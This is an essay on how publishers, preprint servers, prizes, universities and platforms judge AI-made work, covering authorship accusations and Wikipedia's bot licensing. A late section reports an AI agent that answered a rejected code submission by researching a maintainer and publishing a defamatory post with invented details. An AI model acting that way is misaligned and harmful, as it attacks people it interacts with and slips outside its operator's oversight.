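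Moderators could once judge a paper partly by its presentation, since careless authors usually wrote careless-looking papers. Singh (2025), in an essay on arXiv for the research institute Data & Society, argues that polish is no longer the sign of care it was, because AI models can produce the form of scholarship without the substance. This weakens any quality rule that relies on a quick reading. A ban on AI writing would not solve the problem, since someone willing to invent an experiment would presumably also lie about using AI.

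### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who far exceeded it, but AI has made that limit hard to judge. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides on a reasonable rate.

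arXiv received 40,363 submissions that September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts the number of volunteer moderators at about 300. That is roughly 135 papers each per month, or more than 22 hours of unpaid work if a paper takes ten minutes.

One of the main objections to conduct rules is that a reviewer usually has to spend time on a contribution before finding anything wrong with it. A volume limit avoids this problem, since arXiv can refuse a third paper without opening it or proving anything about its author or quality. The penalty is a wait of at most a month for each pair of papers. The drawback is that the limit applies equally to good and bad papers.

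Submissions to arXiv rose despite the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth at the average rate of the previous two years would have brought about 41,500, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. One month is not much evidence, particularly as submissions vary with the academic calendar.

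The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap works. Suppose 30,000 people each submit one paper in a month, 3,500 submit two, and 300 submit ten. The cap stops 2,400 of these 40,000 papers, or 6 percent. At the recent rate of growth, other submissions would replace them in a little over two months. But suppose the papers from the 300 heavy submitters are so bad that each takes half an hour to deal with, while the rest take ten minutes each. The cap then saves about 16 percent of the moderators' time.

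These numbers are invented, but Dietterich has described the problem in similar terms. He blamed "a relatively small proportion of authors" for taking up far too much of the moderators' time and delaying good papers by days or weeks, in a statement quoted by Gault (2026), also of 404 Media. Waiting times and moderators' hours would therefore be a better test of the cap than the number of submissions. If Zhao and colleagues are right that invented references are spread thinly over many papers, a cap does much less about them, because an author who posts one careless paper a year never reaches the limit.

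### Whom the limit burdens

The cap counts papers only against the person who submits them. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month between them, and a paper mill can divide up its submissions just as easily.

arXiv could close this gap by counting every author, but that would create a different unfairness. Some AI conferences already limit papers per author, and Cao (2025), in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, argues that a fairer system is possible than those in use, including the one at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. If a professor's name is on too many papers, rejecting the surplus also punishes the students who wrote them, and for some students it may be their only paper that year.

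Avasthi (2026) thinks the cap mostly burdens people who did nothing wrong, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Papers that the submitter withdraws before publication don't count towards the limit, but rejected papers do, so a moderator's mistake uses up one of the author's two submissions for the month. Avasthi expects this to make people hold back unusual work that a moderator might reject. The limit is also the same in every field, although submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while those in other categories roughly doubled.

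A student with six thesis chapters would need three months to post them. This delay is far less serious than a false accusation, but it could matter when two groups are racing to publish the same result.

Avasthi would prefer arXiv to quickly accept papers that link to raw data, code and a history of earlier versions. Honest researchers already have these, while a paper mill would have to fake them. The proposal would work for many experimental papers but not for mathematical or theory papers, which may have no data. An AI can also generate a plausible dataset, though keeping it consistent with the code and the paper takes more effort than inventing a table. A rule about authorship would not help judge the arguments in this debate. Avasthi's case against the cap is no weaker because he dictated his complaints to Claude and revised the post after arguing with the draft.

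In October 2025, before the cap, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted these types of paper, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. The rule is easy to apply because a moderator can recognise a review article at a glance, but it also turns away good reviews that no journal has yet had time to consider.

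### Judging contribution at SocArXiv

SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, went further and turned away most new papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. It accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. Cohen, its director, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give the server time to write a policy. The restriction was based on a paper's topic rather than its author's conduct or identity, so the server could reject a study of chatbots by a sociologist who had never used one.

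The policy that followed in March 2026 combines several kinds of rule. Its identity rules let authors use AI for translation, copyediting, literature searches and some analysis if they disclose it, but prohibit unedited AI-generated passages and papers to which people contributed only prompts. Moderators also reject invented data and superficial theorising, whoever produced them, and look for an identifiable human author, for instance through ORCID, a registry of researchers. They can ban people for fraud, plagiarism, misrepresentation or repeated violations, and authors can appeal against a rejection.

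SocArXiv gives its moderators a list of warning signs for what it calls "likely-AI slop". One way to tell whether a sign concerns conduct is to ask if it would justify rejecting a paper known to be written by a person.

| Warning sign | Would it justify rejecting a paper by a person? |
|---|---|
| Fake empirical research | Yes |
| A long discussion of methods and data, but no results | Yes |
| A literature review that adds nothing | Yes, under SocArXiv's general standards |
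| A sweeping new "paradigm" with fanciful equations | Usually, if the claims have no support |
| Phoniness or indifference to truth | Only if the moderator can name what is false |
| Many short sections, bullet points and numbered paragraphs | No |

Most of the list therefore describes bad scholarship, which SocArXiv could reject without mentioning AI. The last sign, short sections with bullet points, is purely stylistic. Many people write reports this way, especially outside universities, and independent researchers are among those the server wants to help. "Phoniness" could mean a real fault, such as reporting interviews without ever describing the people interviewed, but a moderator who just finds a paper hollow may be responding to its style.

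Style can also affect how long an author waits. Moderators may put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to papers that look more human. This is a sensible use of scarce time, because a wrong guess delays a paper instead of rejecting it. But authors whose ordinary writing looks suspicious will be delayed repeatedly, and nobody has to tell them why.

Cohen says that people will make the judgements and "will not defer to automated systems", though the policy allows software to help assess some of the warning signs. Human judgement protects authors from a detector's systematic errors but brings back the errors of human readers, who, in the experiment with freelancers' press releases, gave lower marks to writing they suspected was AI-generated. Moderators who are experts in the subject should do better, because they can judge the argument as well as the prose. Cohen's announcement gives no figures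 for rejections or successful appeals, so it is unknown how much better.

SocArXiv could reduce the risk by adopting a rule like Wikipedia's that style alone can't justify a sanction. But its small team of volunteers would then have to spend more time rejecting some papers that are obviously worthless but whose faults are hard to explain in a sentence.

### Social networks and manipulation

Twitter, now X, argued for judging conduct in May 2020, well before ChatGPT. In the company blog post *Bot or not?*, Yoel Roth and Nick Pickles wrote that an account's overall behaviour mattered more than whether software ran it. An automated account can post useful earthquake alerts, and a room full of people can manipulate a debate by hand. Twitter prohibited conduct such as using many accounts to make a topic trend, or buying and selling fake engagement. Roth and Pickles also opposed labelling suspected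 bots, because people were already using the word "bot" to dismiss anonymous users and political opponents, and outsiders judging from public profiles could easily mistake real people for bots.

Facebook, now Meta, took a similar position on what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which groups of accounts work together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, explained in 2018 that the company removed such networks for their deception, not for the content of their posts. In a May 2024 threat report, Meta described a network of 510 Facebook accounts that it linked to STOIC, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and posted comments that were probably AI-generated. Meta could remove the accounts for their false identities whether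 a person or AI wrote the comments, so it did not need a new offence for generative AI.

The evidence in such cases comes largely from records that readers never see, such as how accounts were created and which of them act together, so it doesn't depend on anyone's prose style. But the moderators of a small forum have few such records, and a single account that posts one good AI answer leaves no pattern to find. Platforms that apply these rules may also mistake open coordination for a network of fake accounts, as when members of a campaign group all post the same slogan on the same evening.

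The companies' published totals are a poor measure of accuracy. Meta regularly reports removing hundreds of millions of fake accounts in a quarter, most of them soon after registration, but that number rises when spammers create more accounts as well as when Meta gets better at catching them. Its estimate that fake accounts made up about 4 percent of Facebook's monthly users in early 2024 is more informative, because it covers the accounts Meta missed. Neither figure shows how many real people lost their accounts.

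### Bandcamp and Spotify

Two music services have chosen opposite rules for music made with AI. Bandcamp, where listeners buy music directly from artists, announced in January 2026 that it would not allow music made wholly or in substantial part by AI. Spotify, a streaming service, announced in September 2025 that musicians could use AI, but it would act against spam and impersonation.

| | Bandcamp | Spotify |
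|---|---|---|
| Rule | No music made wholly or substantially by AI | No spam and no unauthorised imitation of an artist's voice |
| Proof | Suspicion can be enough | Signs such as mass uploads, duplicates and very short tracks, or an artist's complaint |
| Penalty | Removal | Removal, or exclusion from recommendations |
| Disclosure of AI use | Does not make AI music acceptable | Voluntary, in a track's credits |
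| Removals reported in the announcement | None | More than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months |

Spotify's figure is very large for a service with a catalogue of roughly 100 million tracks. It covers all kinds of spam, including copies of existing songs and recordings cut short to collect more royalties, so it is not a count of AI music. The figure shows that a platform can enforce a conduct rule at this scale without deciding who or what made each recording. Spotify published no estimate of how many honest musicians lost tracks or how much spam remained, so the accuracy of its enforcement is unknown.

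The two rules differ most over competent AI music. In mid-2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown gained over a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its makers acknowledged that it was a synthetic project. It had not flooded the service with tracks or copied a known singer's voice, so it would probably have complied with the rules Spotify announced that autumn. Bandcamp's rule would exclude it, and someone who buys an album to support a musician may well think that is right. On Spotify, listeners who care would depend on the makers to disclose their use of AI.

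The two platforms also risk wrongly penalizing different people. Spotify could mistake someone who uploads hundreds of short recordings of rain or white noise for a spammer, but that person could lower the risk by changing how they upload. Bandcamp could mistake synthetic-sounding music for AI work. Some electronic music is meant to sound synthetic, and its makers can hardly avoid suspicion without making different music. Bandcamp asks users to report tracks that appear to rely heavily on AI and reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone. Its staff may require much better evidence in practice, but the announcement did not commit them to that.

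## Writers and students accused of using AI

Writing contests, publishers and universities usually want work by a particular person, so they have to ask who wrote a text when someone accuses its author of using AI. Several such accusations became public in 2026. Some authors were found not to have used AI, some were found to have used it, and other cases remain unsettled. Even a firm denial from the author doesn't prove that an untested accusation is wrong.

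### Two prizewinners whom the organisers cleared

On 12 May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused Jamir Nazir, the Trinidadian winner for the Caribbean, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Repeating Islands, 2026) reports that they pointed to features of its style and shared detector results. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone also ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram without the writers' permission. Pangram flagged at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers.

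On 19 May, the director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI, and that until a reliable test existed the prize "must operate on the principle of trust" (Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). The Foundation then spent a month investigating. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) reports that staff interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. The Foundation concluded that AI had not written any of the winning stories, and Nazir later won the overall prize from 7,806 entries.

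The investigators saw material that the accusers hadn't seen, and the writers cooperated fully. But the Foundation was judging its own competition after publicly standing by its writers, and Farook described the documents without publishing them. The Foundation also declined to use a detector, partly because of concerns about consent and ownership of unpublished work, though these concerns were weaker for the winning stories, which *Granta* had already published. Farook's other reason was that a detector can't provide conclusive evidence on its own, but the Foundation could have considered a detector's result alongside the drafts.

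*Granta* made its own inquiry by asking Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked it for this. Desai and colleagues argue that the magazine was only a few months early in relying on a general-purpose model, since the best ones now match specialised detectors. *Granta* has stopped publishing the prize's winners, so the dispute will also hurt future winners.

The prize's rules were also unclear. Lit Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* points out that they had no clause restricting AI tools, although entrants had to confirm that their work was original and their own. A writer who used a chatbot to correct grammar could reasonably have thought this was allowed.

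The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation in October. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the winning story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the only part Pangram did not attribute to AI was an excerpt from another author's poem. The organisers interviewed Kundizeza and examined the drafts and their metadata with help from outside experts. They established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The organisers confirmed the award in November.

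*The Atlantic* defended its article by noting that Pangram had classed the stories of all 25 previous winners as entirely human. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human story in ten would still clear all 25 about 7 percent of the time. The large controlled tests are better evidence for Pangram, but they mostly used writing from before ChatGPT, and their results may not hold for recent literary fiction. The 27 hours of work are hard to reconcile with a story pasted from a chatbot in one go, though a time total alone doesn't show where each sentence came from.

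Outsiders can't resolve this conflict without seeing the drafts. The prize's organizers still had to decide, and a writer's own files are a fairer basis for a decision than a score the writer can't question.

Kundizeza kept the prize money but told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram result. Readers may also enjoy an accused writer's work less. In *Defending the Human* (2026), an essay on his site Trace & Address, the literature professor David Gaertner cites 16 experiments with more than 27,000 readers, who rated the same poems and stories lower when told that a machine had written them. The experiments tested the effect of labels, not of dismissed accusations, so they don't show how much of the damage lasts after an organiser clears someone.

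### A university finding that a court annulled

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay in November 2024. Newby is autistic and had help from a tutor in the university's support programme. The professor gave the essay a zero, and Turnitin's detector scored it as 100 percent AI-generated. Newsday reported that the essay was deemed "too advanced" for a first-year student.

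Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, run by his parents, that gave the essay a 0 percent chance of being AI-written. The university's academic integrity officer still recorded a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. If he missed it, he would be unable to register for classes, and a second violation could lead to expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal four days after issuing the finding.

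In January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). The professor had emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and had encouraged him to contest the finding. The judge held that this email undermined the accusation. The judge also found that Adelphi had denied Newby the adviser its code of conduct promised, and that the officer had not considered the two favourable detector results. The judge added that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not meaningful.

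CBS News incorrectly reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI. In cases like this, a New York court asks only whether a private university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. The ruling is therefore strong evidence that Adelphi treated Newby unfairly, but it doesn't establish that Turnitin's score was wrong.

The two favourable results also do not cancel Turnitin's. A detector that misses most AI text will label almost everything human, so how much a "human" result counts depends on the detector's error rates, which the ruling does not cover. It was still unfair to count the university's detector and ignore the student's.

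Part of the dispute concerned Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct text or generate it. The professor reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly but denied using AI to fabricate the essay. Newby's petition states that he denied using it to write the essay. A student who had used Grammarly only to fix spelling could truthfully make both the admission and the denial, so a university that wants to punish the use of generated text needs to find out which Grammarly functions the student used.

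Newby needed a lawyer, and the ruling came 14 months after the zero. Most students ordered to attend a workshop would probably attend it rather than contest the order.

### Two accusations that publishers upheld

The debut novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), was in contention for the 2026 Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize. In September a social media account alleged that Pangram had found excerpts to be almost entirely AI-written. The Académie Goncourt then dropped the book, citing analyses by researchers and journalists. At the time, Orélien also faced claims that he had plagiarised in earlier work (Glorieux, 2026, *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations*).

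In October, Orélien admitted the earlier plagiarism but denied using AI for the novel. The next day, Fragasso-Marquis (2026) reported in *Utilisation de l'IA* that Orélien's publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, had no proof of AI use. Boréal helped him gather evidence of how he had written the book, but he gave up, according to Glorieux (2026) in *Allégations d'IA*. A few days later, Boréal announced that metadata in some documents indicated AI use during the writing. It ended its relationship with Orélien and will not reprint the novel (Glorieux-Stryckman (2026), in *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence*).

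Boréal's finding gains some credibility because the publisher was willing to support Orélien a week earlier and changed its position after examining documents. But neither Boréal's account of the metadata nor the Pangram result shows how much of the novel an AI wrote. The Académie acted almost four weeks before Boréal announced its finding, and these reports mention no appeal against either decision.

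According to a headline carried by Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026), the prize's eventual winner, Philippe Jaenada, admitted a day after winning that he had used AI, and questions of double standards followed. Whether the Académie treated the two writers differently depends on what each used AI for.

In the other case, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 and withdrew the British edition after an investigation. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ballard said an acquaintance hired to work on an earlier, self-published version had used AI without her knowledge. If that is true, it would be wrong to accuse Ballard of knowingly using AI, even though a detector would be right to flag the book's text. Ballard told the *New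 York Times* that she was taking legal action.

### Accusations that remain unsettled

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Texas, sold his first crime novel in July 2026 after 14 publishers bid for it. The two-book deal with Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, was reportedly worth $2 million to $2.5 million. People who had read the manuscript then began saying it sounded like AI. Falade's agents withdrew the book on 29 July.

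The agents did not announce that an AI had written the manuscript. They had asked Falade about AI use before the sale and accepted his answers, but parts of his account changed at a meeting on the day of the withdrawal. Sandy Hodgman, who handled foreign rights, said they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". Neither Illingworth nor SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) explains what changed in his account, so readers can't judge how serious the change was.

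The publicly reported evidence was mostly stylistic: "this, not that" sentences, odd metaphors and flat prose. Falade says that a journalist also ran the manuscript through detection software without his consent, and that the resulting report listed 46 em dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" constructions. Those counts mean little without the length of the text. In an 80,000-word novel, 46 em dashes would be about one every 1,700 words.

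Falade denies writing the book with AI. He acknowledges that he used an AI model on his own computer for research, including on the chemistry of disposing of a body. He says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages documenting the book's development, and that "no one asked me anything" when the rumours began. SmarterArticles reports no tribunal, appeal or finding of fact. Falade may have lost a career-making deal over a false suspicion, or his agents may have had good reason to stop vouching for him. An independent examination of his drafts would be the best way to find out.

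The broadcaster CBC faces a similar problem with two of its 2026 literary prizes. The short story prize went to "A Season of Crows" by Larah Luna, and the poetry prize to "The Hydrangea" by Adam Keith Johnston. In late November the *Discordia Review*, a literary newsletter, ran both through the AI detector Pangram after a reader's tip and reported that each scored 100 percent AI. The newsletter called this evidence "circumstantial". Originality.ai then scored the story at 97 percent and the poem at 88 percent. Both writers say they wrote their entries themselves, according to CityNews Vancouver's *CBC literary prize dispute sparks another debate over AI allegations* (2026).

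Originality.ai's chief executive pointed out that Luna's was the only one of 35 CBC short stories that its detector classed as likely AI-generated. In Epoch AI's test, however, that detector wrongly flagged about one human fiction passage in ten. At that rate, it would flag at least one of 35 human-written stories 97 percent of the time. Its agreement with Pangram on the same story is more significant, though two detectors can make the same mistake. The published error rates are a poor guide for the poem because the large tests used mainly prose. Audet (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly*, describes a poem of bare images in brief sentences and stanzas, which gives a detector little to analyze.

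A CBC spokesperson told The Canadian Press that its rules bar AI-generated text, that at least five established writers read each shortlisted work, and that finalists sign a waiver confirming they used no AI. The spokesperson would not say whether CBC was reviewing the two entries. The rules let CBC disqualify anyone who can't provide "adequate proof" of eligibility but, as Gaertner notes, don't define proof of human authorship. As of 7 December, he had seen no announcement of a review. Johnston has offered to cooperate with one.

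Both winners keep their prizes for now. Johnston's includes $6,000 and a two-week residency. But until CBC decides, neither writer has been cleared or has a ruling to appeal.

### Two platform users' own accounts

*I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI* (Lizabeth, 2026) is a first-hand account by a Substack writer whose second language is English. Some weeks after Substack introduced its Pangram scan, the site flagged a post that Lizabeth says was written in a notes app, in a place with barely any internet. Lizabeth shortened sentences and cut passages, but the post still scored 67 percent AI. Months later, the same text scored 100 percent human.

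If Lizabeth's account is accurate, at least one of those scores was badly wrong. An update to the detector may explain the change, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which one was right. Substack removed nothing, and Lizabeth was able to turn the scan off. The harm Lizabeth describes is humiliation and having to prove being human.

The Wikipedia editor of 16 years who complained of a wrong accusation had written most of the article, according to the editor's own post. Wikipedia's arbitration committee summarily dismissed the editor's complaint, and the Wikimedia Foundation's trust and safety team rejected another without giving a reason. The editor also points to a dispute about an article on Fern Cave, a cultural site of the Modoc people in California (*Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*). That article's author had to deny four times that they had used AI. The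 discussion also contained hidden text meant to expose anyone using a chatbot to write replies, and the author never triggered it.

The editor links to the Fern Cave discussion, so readers can check that part of the account. The complaint about the editor's own case is harder to assess without the other side's evidence. Rejecting a complaint doesn't prove the accusation was correct, particularly if the body that rejected it gave no reason.

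### What counts as proof of human work

The records that cleared Kundizeza resemble those that Boréal used against Orélien. One advantage of drafts and metadata over a plain denial is that they can support either side. But each kind of record has gaps, and some honest writers have no drafts or metadata.

| Record | What it helps establish | What it leaves open | Who may lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
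| Version history | The text grew over days or weeks | Whether the writer was retyping a chatbot's text | People who write by hand or in an app that keeps no history |
| Dated drafts and notes | How the plot or argument changed | Whether a chatbot suggested the changes | People who overwrite their files or finish in one sitting |
| Messages to friends or tutors | The work existed by a certain date | Who chose the final wording | People who work alone |
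| A log of AI use | What the writer asked for and kept | Any uses the writer left out | People who never expected an accusation |
| An interview | The writer knows the work and can explain it | Who chose the final wording | People who struggle to explain themselves under pressure |

Illingworth recommends writing in software that saves every version, because nobody can fake three weeks of edits after being accused. Version history protects well against careless cheating, but much less against someone who plans ahead, who could retype a chatbot's text over three weeks or have an AI agent do it.

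Missing records are also weaker evidence of guilt than they seem. Suppose 70 percent of honest writers can produce a convincing version history, and 40 percent of writers who used AI can too. Then 30 percent of the honest writers and 60 percent of the AI users lack one, so a missing history only doubles the odds that a writer used AI. If a prize's organizers disqualified every accused writer without a history, they would punish 30 percent of the innocent ones.

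New writers are at a particular disadvantage. Thompson (2026) reports in *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* that Canada's top book prizes largely rely on publishers to check that a person wrote the work. The director of the Giller Prize, which bars AI-written works, argues that publishers are better placed to judge because they work closely with their authors. Luna and Johnston had no earlier publications, so no publisher could vouch for them and reviewers had no earlier work to compare. Students who get help from a tutor face another difficulty because their drafts may contain sentences or corrections that are not in their usual style.

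Proving authorship can also intrude on a writer's privacy. Johnston has said that "The Hydrangea" grew out of autobiographical writing about his mother's death. Gaertner objects that people are asking Johnston "to put his private life on display" to answer the accusation. A prize could reduce the intrusion by having one independent reviewer read the drafts in confidence. The writer would also need to know in advance what evidence the reviewer will accept, and be able to appeal to someone else.

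Since its review, the Caine Prize has required AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers. CBC's finalists had also signed one. A declaration makes the rule clear and gives a prize grounds to act against a writer who lies, but it doesn't help anyone discover the lie.

### Whether a conduct rule would have helped

The Commonwealth, Caine and CBC contests reward human writing, so a conduct rule would not have removed the need to ask who wrote the winners' work. Even a rule against false declarations would have required the same evidence of authorship.

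A publisher also has a commercial reason to care whether AI wrote a book. SmarterArticles explains that American copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship, so a publisher that pays millions for exclusive rights to a novel may not get them. Minotaur would therefore have had to consider whether AI wrote Falade's book even if it thought the book was good.

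Orélien's admitted plagiarism is different, because anyone can check for plagiarism by comparing two texts. A prize with a rule about an author's past conduct could have excluded him for it without investigating AI use. But the plagiarism was in earlier work, so excluding him would have been a judgement on the author rather than the novel.

The history essay was supposed to show what Newby could do, so Adelphi had good reason to care who wrote it. A fair procedure would have helped him more than a conduct rule. The professor could have asked him to explain the essay's argument, and a second official could have heard his appeal.

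A conduct rule would have helped the two platform users most. In Lizabeth's account, nobody complained that the post was spam, plagiarised or false, so Substack would have had no reason to examine it under such a rule. On Wikipedia, a reviewer could have checked the disputed article against its sources. A dispute about a source can be unpleasant too, but the editor could have answered it by citing a page number instead of repeating a denial.

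Neither rules that judge conduct nor rules that ban AI authors cover outsiders who publish accusations. CBC can decide what happens to a prize, but it can't stop a newsletter from publishing a score from Pangram, an AI detector.

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

Researchers can't use public cases to calculate how often accusations are wrong, because those cases don't show how many accusations people made or how many were false. News outlets cover prizewinners and million-dollar deals, but a student who quietly accepts a penalty goes unreported, whether guilty or not.

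The number of wrongly accused writers is also weak evidence of a detector's accuracy. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent will wrongly flag about ten of 100,000 human-written texts, and one with a rate of 1 percent will wrongly flag about ten of 1,000. News coverage of the ten writers could look the same in both cases, even though the second detector's false positive rate is a hundred times higher.

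The same problem affects claims about racial bias. NPR reports that all the authors accused in the year's literary prize scandals were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, calls the pattern racism. Falade says that three Black authors had major deals cancelled or disrupted after suspicions of AI use. This is a good reason to investigate who gets accused. Researchers would also need to know which white authors' work people had scanned, and the results, to distinguish biased detectors from biased choices about whom to scan.

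Even a university's complete records would not give a false positive rate. Staff dismiss some cases because the student is innocent and others because they can't prove misconduct, and some innocent students accept a penalty to avoid a long dispute.

A prize's organizers could, however, roughly estimate how often their procedure would fail to clear honest writers. They could ask winners from before ChatGPT for the drafts and timestamps they now expect from accused writers, and count the share who couldn't produce them. People may keep better records now that they expect accusations, though.

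## Declared AI agents, verified people and responsible operators

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, closed a code submission because it came from an AI. The account that sent it, MJ Rathbun, had a website that identified it as an AI agent, so Shambaugh didn't have to use a detector or guess from its style, and nobody disputed that the code came from an AI. People then argued about whether a project should turn away an openly declared AI, and who should be responsible for one that misbehaves.

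### The agent that attacked a maintainer

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. A text file called SOUL.md sets each agent's personality, and the agent can edit that file. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes people starting these agents and checking on them a week later.

The submission addressed a task the maintainers had tagged "Good first issue", meaning an easy one for people new to the project. In *WTF*, Mossdorf quotes Shambaugh's explanation that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Matplotlib also required a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it.

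The agent then published a post on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of the closed submission. It wrote there, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the post, the agent claimed a 36 percent speed increase, compared with 25 percent for one of Shambaugh's own accepted changes, and blamed prejudice for the different treatment. It also called Shambaugh insecure and accused him of protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says that the agent had searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

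A day later the agent published an apology, writing that it had "crossed a line", but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog instead of his account or the full discussion. His estimate is one person's impression of scattered comments, but it suggests the attack persuaded some readers.

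The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and after the backlash told the agent only to "act more professional". The SOUL.md file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

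Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent probability that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a person pretended to be an agent. The submission, the attack and the apology fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests automation. But the operator remains anonymous and could have invented their account of events, and the only activity logs are the public ones on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. Willison also points out that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do this sort of thing while staying in full control of it.

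### Why the maintainers turned the code away

The closure enforced an identity rule, with the agent's own declaration as evidence, while the attack was a matter of conduct. Shambaugh told the agent that such personal attacks would normally justify an immediate ban, but he held back because the situation was so new. A person who published the same post could have faced the same ban. The project also didn't need to know how autonomous the agent was, because the account had broken the project's code of conduct in all three of Shambaugh's scenarios.

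A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on technical grounds. The maintainers later decided that the speed increase was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code anyway. But an agent with instructions not to stand down might have reacted the same way to a technical rejection. Neither kind of rule gave the project any power over the agent's blog.

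"Judge the code, not the coder" is the main argument for conduct rules, and it works well when a project only wants the code. On this task, the maintainers wanted a newcomer to learn how to contribute. For that reason Shambaugh, who had found the possible improvement himself, spent more time measuring it and writing it up than he would have needed to make the change. When an AI agent completes such a task, the project gets a small fix it could have had sooner and loses the chance to train someone.

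The task therefore resembled a writing contest, where AI authorship disqualifies an entry however good it is. One difference is that an expert human programmer who took the task would also have defeated its purpose. The maintainers could have reserved it for newcomers without mentioning AI, and the agent would still have been ineligible.

Their other reasons apply to every task. Reviewing code takes volunteers' time, which they may be happy to spend on a newcomer who could stay for years. They also want someone to answer for the code and the contributor's conduct. Shambaugh notes that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it, but that nobody could find out whose computer this one was running on.

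News coverage of the case showed why that matters. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about it with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Shambaugh complained publicly, and the editors withdrew the article and admitted what had happened. The harm was similar to that of the agent's post, but Ars Technica had editors who could investigate and a reputation to protect. The agent's operator kept it running for six days after the attack and faced no public consequences under their own name.

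### How Wikipedia licenses bots

English Wikipedia has allowed automated accounts for many years, but it treats them differently from people. As of May 2024, its bot policy called for extra caution because bots can edit much faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do a lot of damage.

An operator who wants to run a bot must first apply for approval and state exactly what it will do. Other editors can comment, and a group of experienced volunteers usually authorises a short trial, during which the operator must check the edits and repair any mistakes. If the trial goes well and the community wants the task done, the group approves that task only. A bot approved to archive old discussions can't correct articles without a new application. One editor compares approval to a driving licence, which even good drivers need and which doesn't entitle them to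 speed.

A bot's user page must clearly identify its operator, who has to answer questions and repair any damage. Without special permission, a bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot that runs without approval, even if its edits are good.

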